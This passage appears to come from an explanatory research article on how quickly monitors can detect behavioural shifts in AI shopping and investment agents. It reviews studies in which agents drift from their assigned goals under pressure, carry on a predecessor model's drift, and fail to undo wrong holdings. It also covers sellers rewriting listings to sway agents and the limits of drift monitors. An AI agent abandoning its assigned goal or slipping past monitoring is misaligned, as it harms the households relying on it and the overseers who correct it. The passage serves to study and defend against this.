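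Sellers can also cause steps, and their changes don't appear in any update log. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the title of one product in each category to appeal to shopping agents, using only the product's real features. They compared 200 trials before the rewrite with 200 after. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the shopping agent. Three-quarters of the individual changes in share were not statistically significant, but the largest increase was 23.6 points.

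If many sellers rewrite their listings at different times, these steps could add up to something like a ramp. The agent's operator would find nothing in its own records to explain it.

### Drift between updates

Allouah and colleagues ran the same experiment in early August and late September 2025 to look for drift without an announced update. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew stronger, with the advantage in odds rising from 41% to 93%. Two measurements about seven weeks apart can't show whether that change was sudden or gradual.

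The results also limit how much the two stable models' price sensitivity could have changed. ACES estimates a price coefficient, which measures how strongly a higher price deters the agent. If products are otherwise identical and their prices vary as much as the experiment's random price changes, each 0.1 increase in the coefficient raises the average price paid by roughly 0.9%. An increase from −1.6 to −1.4 therefore raises it by about 1.8%. Given the published standard errors, a change in price sensitivity is unlikely to have raised the average price paid by either model by more than about 2%.

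Gemini's coefficient moved from −2.19 to −1.96, which corresponds to a price rise of about 2%. The change is two standard errors, which is unremarkable among the 30 coefficients compared. If it was real, it would raise the illustrative agent's average purchase by about 80 cents, and a CUSUM would take roughly 4,800 purchases to detect the increase.

An ACES agent starts each trial with no memory of earlier ones, so the experiment can't detect drift that builds up over a long task. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of drift in a simulated investment fund. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. Its instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit. It then received emails and news articles that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as reducing emissions, but contained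 no direct instruction to switch.

The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, and calculated

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − same share with pressure

A negative result counts as zero. If the agent invests 80% of its budget as intended without pressure and 60% under pressure, the drift is 0.2.

The study tested four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After 30 quarters, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was lower emissions. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only one, and ordering it to ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case.

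These shifts are very large compared with the $6 rise. If quarters are independent, a shift of 0.5 in the budget share gives at least 0.5 units of evidence per quarter, by the same minimum used for product shares. Lorden's rule then puts the delay at 18 quarters or less. But quarters are probably far from independent, since the agent can see its earlier choices.

Because the score is cumulative, it is hard to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. Suppose an agent invests its whole budget as intended for 10 quarters and none of it afterwards. The score rises gradually, to 0.33 after 15 quarters, 0.5 after 20 and 0.67 after 30, even though the agent's behaviour changed all at once.

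In a harder test, agents had to pursue the competing goal temporarily, then return to their main one. They drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in 240 runs, even after temporary phases of up to 64 quarters.

Arike and colleagues found some evidence that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. Filling the history with a repeated meaningless word caused little drift, but filling it with examples of the agent giving nonsense answers caused much more. A shopping agent might similarly keep buying expensive brands because its order history is full of them.

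The agents were also more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones. A household's agent might similarly fail to cancel a subscription. A chart of payments would not reveal this error, because spending would stay the same.

### Inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with newer models. They used a score that describes the portfolio in each quarter, so an agent can recover:

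drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (intended investments − competing investments) / total budget

The score is again 0.2 when 80% of the money is in the intended stocks and 20% is in the others. A score of 1 means all the money is in the wrong stocks.

Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini showed close to zero drift for 30 quarters. The newer models then took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and received its full history. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further over the next 10 quarters. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. When the inherited history included a temporary goal that had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 fully recovered every time.

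Updating to a better model may therefore not end a shift if the new model reads the old one's order history. But the effect depends on the setting. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, most models recovered. None of the tests covered household shopping.

The follow-up gives better evidence on whether goal drift happens as a step change. In one test, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's instructions after 15 quarters. The models then nearly always followed either the new goal or the old one completely. This looks like a step change, although a deliberate change of instructions caused it.

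Some of the takeover tests produced both a step and a ramp. Several models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held, so their purchases changed immediately while their portfolios as a whole changed slowly. A spending monitor would register the step because it records purchases.

### Tests of drift monitors

Several teams have tested monitors on AI systems, but not on shopping agents' spending. Most of the changes they tried to detect were much larger than 0.1 standard deviations.

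*Nautilus Compass* (2026) tests for departures from the intended behaviour of coding agents by comparing each user prompt with a set of example texts and calculating a drift score. The score reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen case of drift scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case 92% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to δ = 2, a shift that even a Shewhart chart detects after about six observations. For the illustrative agent's $6 rise, a single purchase has an AUC of 0.53, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

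*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* directly measured how many tokens detectors took to notice the start of made-up text. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM that learned its evidence scores from examples took 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simple detector that judged each token separately. The CUSUM's figure excludes the cases it missed.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well models could monitor something that kept changing, such as a budget or an inventory, over dialogues of 100 turns. With the full conversation in view, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns, even though the questions did not get harder. Accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher when the models were given a correct summary instead.

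Şenol ran CUSUM, EWMA and three other detectors on measures of answer quality. Some of these measures, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, can be computed without knowing the right answer. No detector gave reliable early warning across models. Consistency and logical coherence fell much less than accuracy. Repeated answers became more similar, and the models often made the same mistake each time.

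Short records also made small shifts hard to detect. Suppose a monitor may raise a false alarm in no more than 5% of 100-turn dialogues, or about once in 2,000 turns. By Siegmund's formula, the shift must then be at least about half a standard deviation for a perfectly tuned CUSUM to detect it within 33 turns on average, the time Şenol allowed. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations (δ = 0.1) would take about 330 turns to detect, more than three times the length of the dialogue.

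*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a simulation with far more data, from the bank Santander's AI lab. A group of agents made 400 decisions per time step in eight categories, one of which was prohibited. An outcome monitor tracked how often the agents chose the prohibited category, and a distribution monitor compared the mix of all eight categories with the expected mix. The researchers set both monitors to give false alarms in at most 5% of runs without drift.

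The distribution monitor signalled a median of 65 steps before prohibited decisions passed 10% of the total, compared with 12 steps for the outcome monitor. But the researchers had designed the drift so that only the mix of permitted categories changed during the first 70 steps, which left the outcome monitor nothing to detect. If prohibited decisions had increased from the start, the distribution monitor would have lost most or all of its advantage.

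The clean runs also contained no legitimate changes in the mix, and the same monitor might signal those too.

Detection can be slow even with a warning of 65 steps. Based on the two medians, the distribution monitor took at least 17 steps, or about 6,800 decisions, to signal after the drift began. An agent that makes 100 purchases a month would take more than five years to make that many decisions.

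The moving chart that Helm and colleagues tested also detected ramps poorly. A disruption that built up over 800 steps stayed mostly within the chart's limits.

### What has yet to be measured

No published study appears to follow an agent's real purchases through a shift of known size and date, partly because few people have let agents buy without asking first. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that the operator of one large assistant scaled back its in-chat checkout in March 2026 and sent buyers to the shops' own checkouts.

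This may be changing, since millions of people have set up Meta's Muse. Researchers could use its records to answer many of the open questions if Meta published them. The x402 payment records are public, but they don't show which payers were spending as intended.

| Quantity needed to estimate a delay | Measured so far | Not yet measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the shift | Product shares at one update; data spending for two versions of one model | Change in a household agent's average purchase |
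| Baseline standard deviation | Spread across many payers, in x402 data | Spread of one unchanged agent's purchases |
| Step or ramp | A change in choices between two model versions; sudden goal changes in simulations | Purchase-by-purchase records of a real shift |
| Frequency of shifts | One model in three changed over about seven weeks | Rate over a year or more |
| Dependence between purchases | Nothing for shopping agents | Correlation between one agent's successive purchases |

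The missing standard deviation matters most, because calculating the detection delay requires it even when the rise in dollars is known. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so their results can't separate an agent's own variability from differences between tasks.

A larger experiment could fill this gap by giving the old and new versions of an agent the same shopping lists, several times each. With a standard deviation of $60, it would need about 1,240 purchases from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a $6 rise at the 5% level. If the lists explained 75% of the variance, about 310 would be enough. With 80 independent purchases per version, the smallest rise it could detect with the same probability would be about $24.

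If the agents made these purchases in a mock shop, the only expense would be computing. But they would also need months of order history, because drift that builds up from past purchases can't appear in an agent that starts fresh each time.
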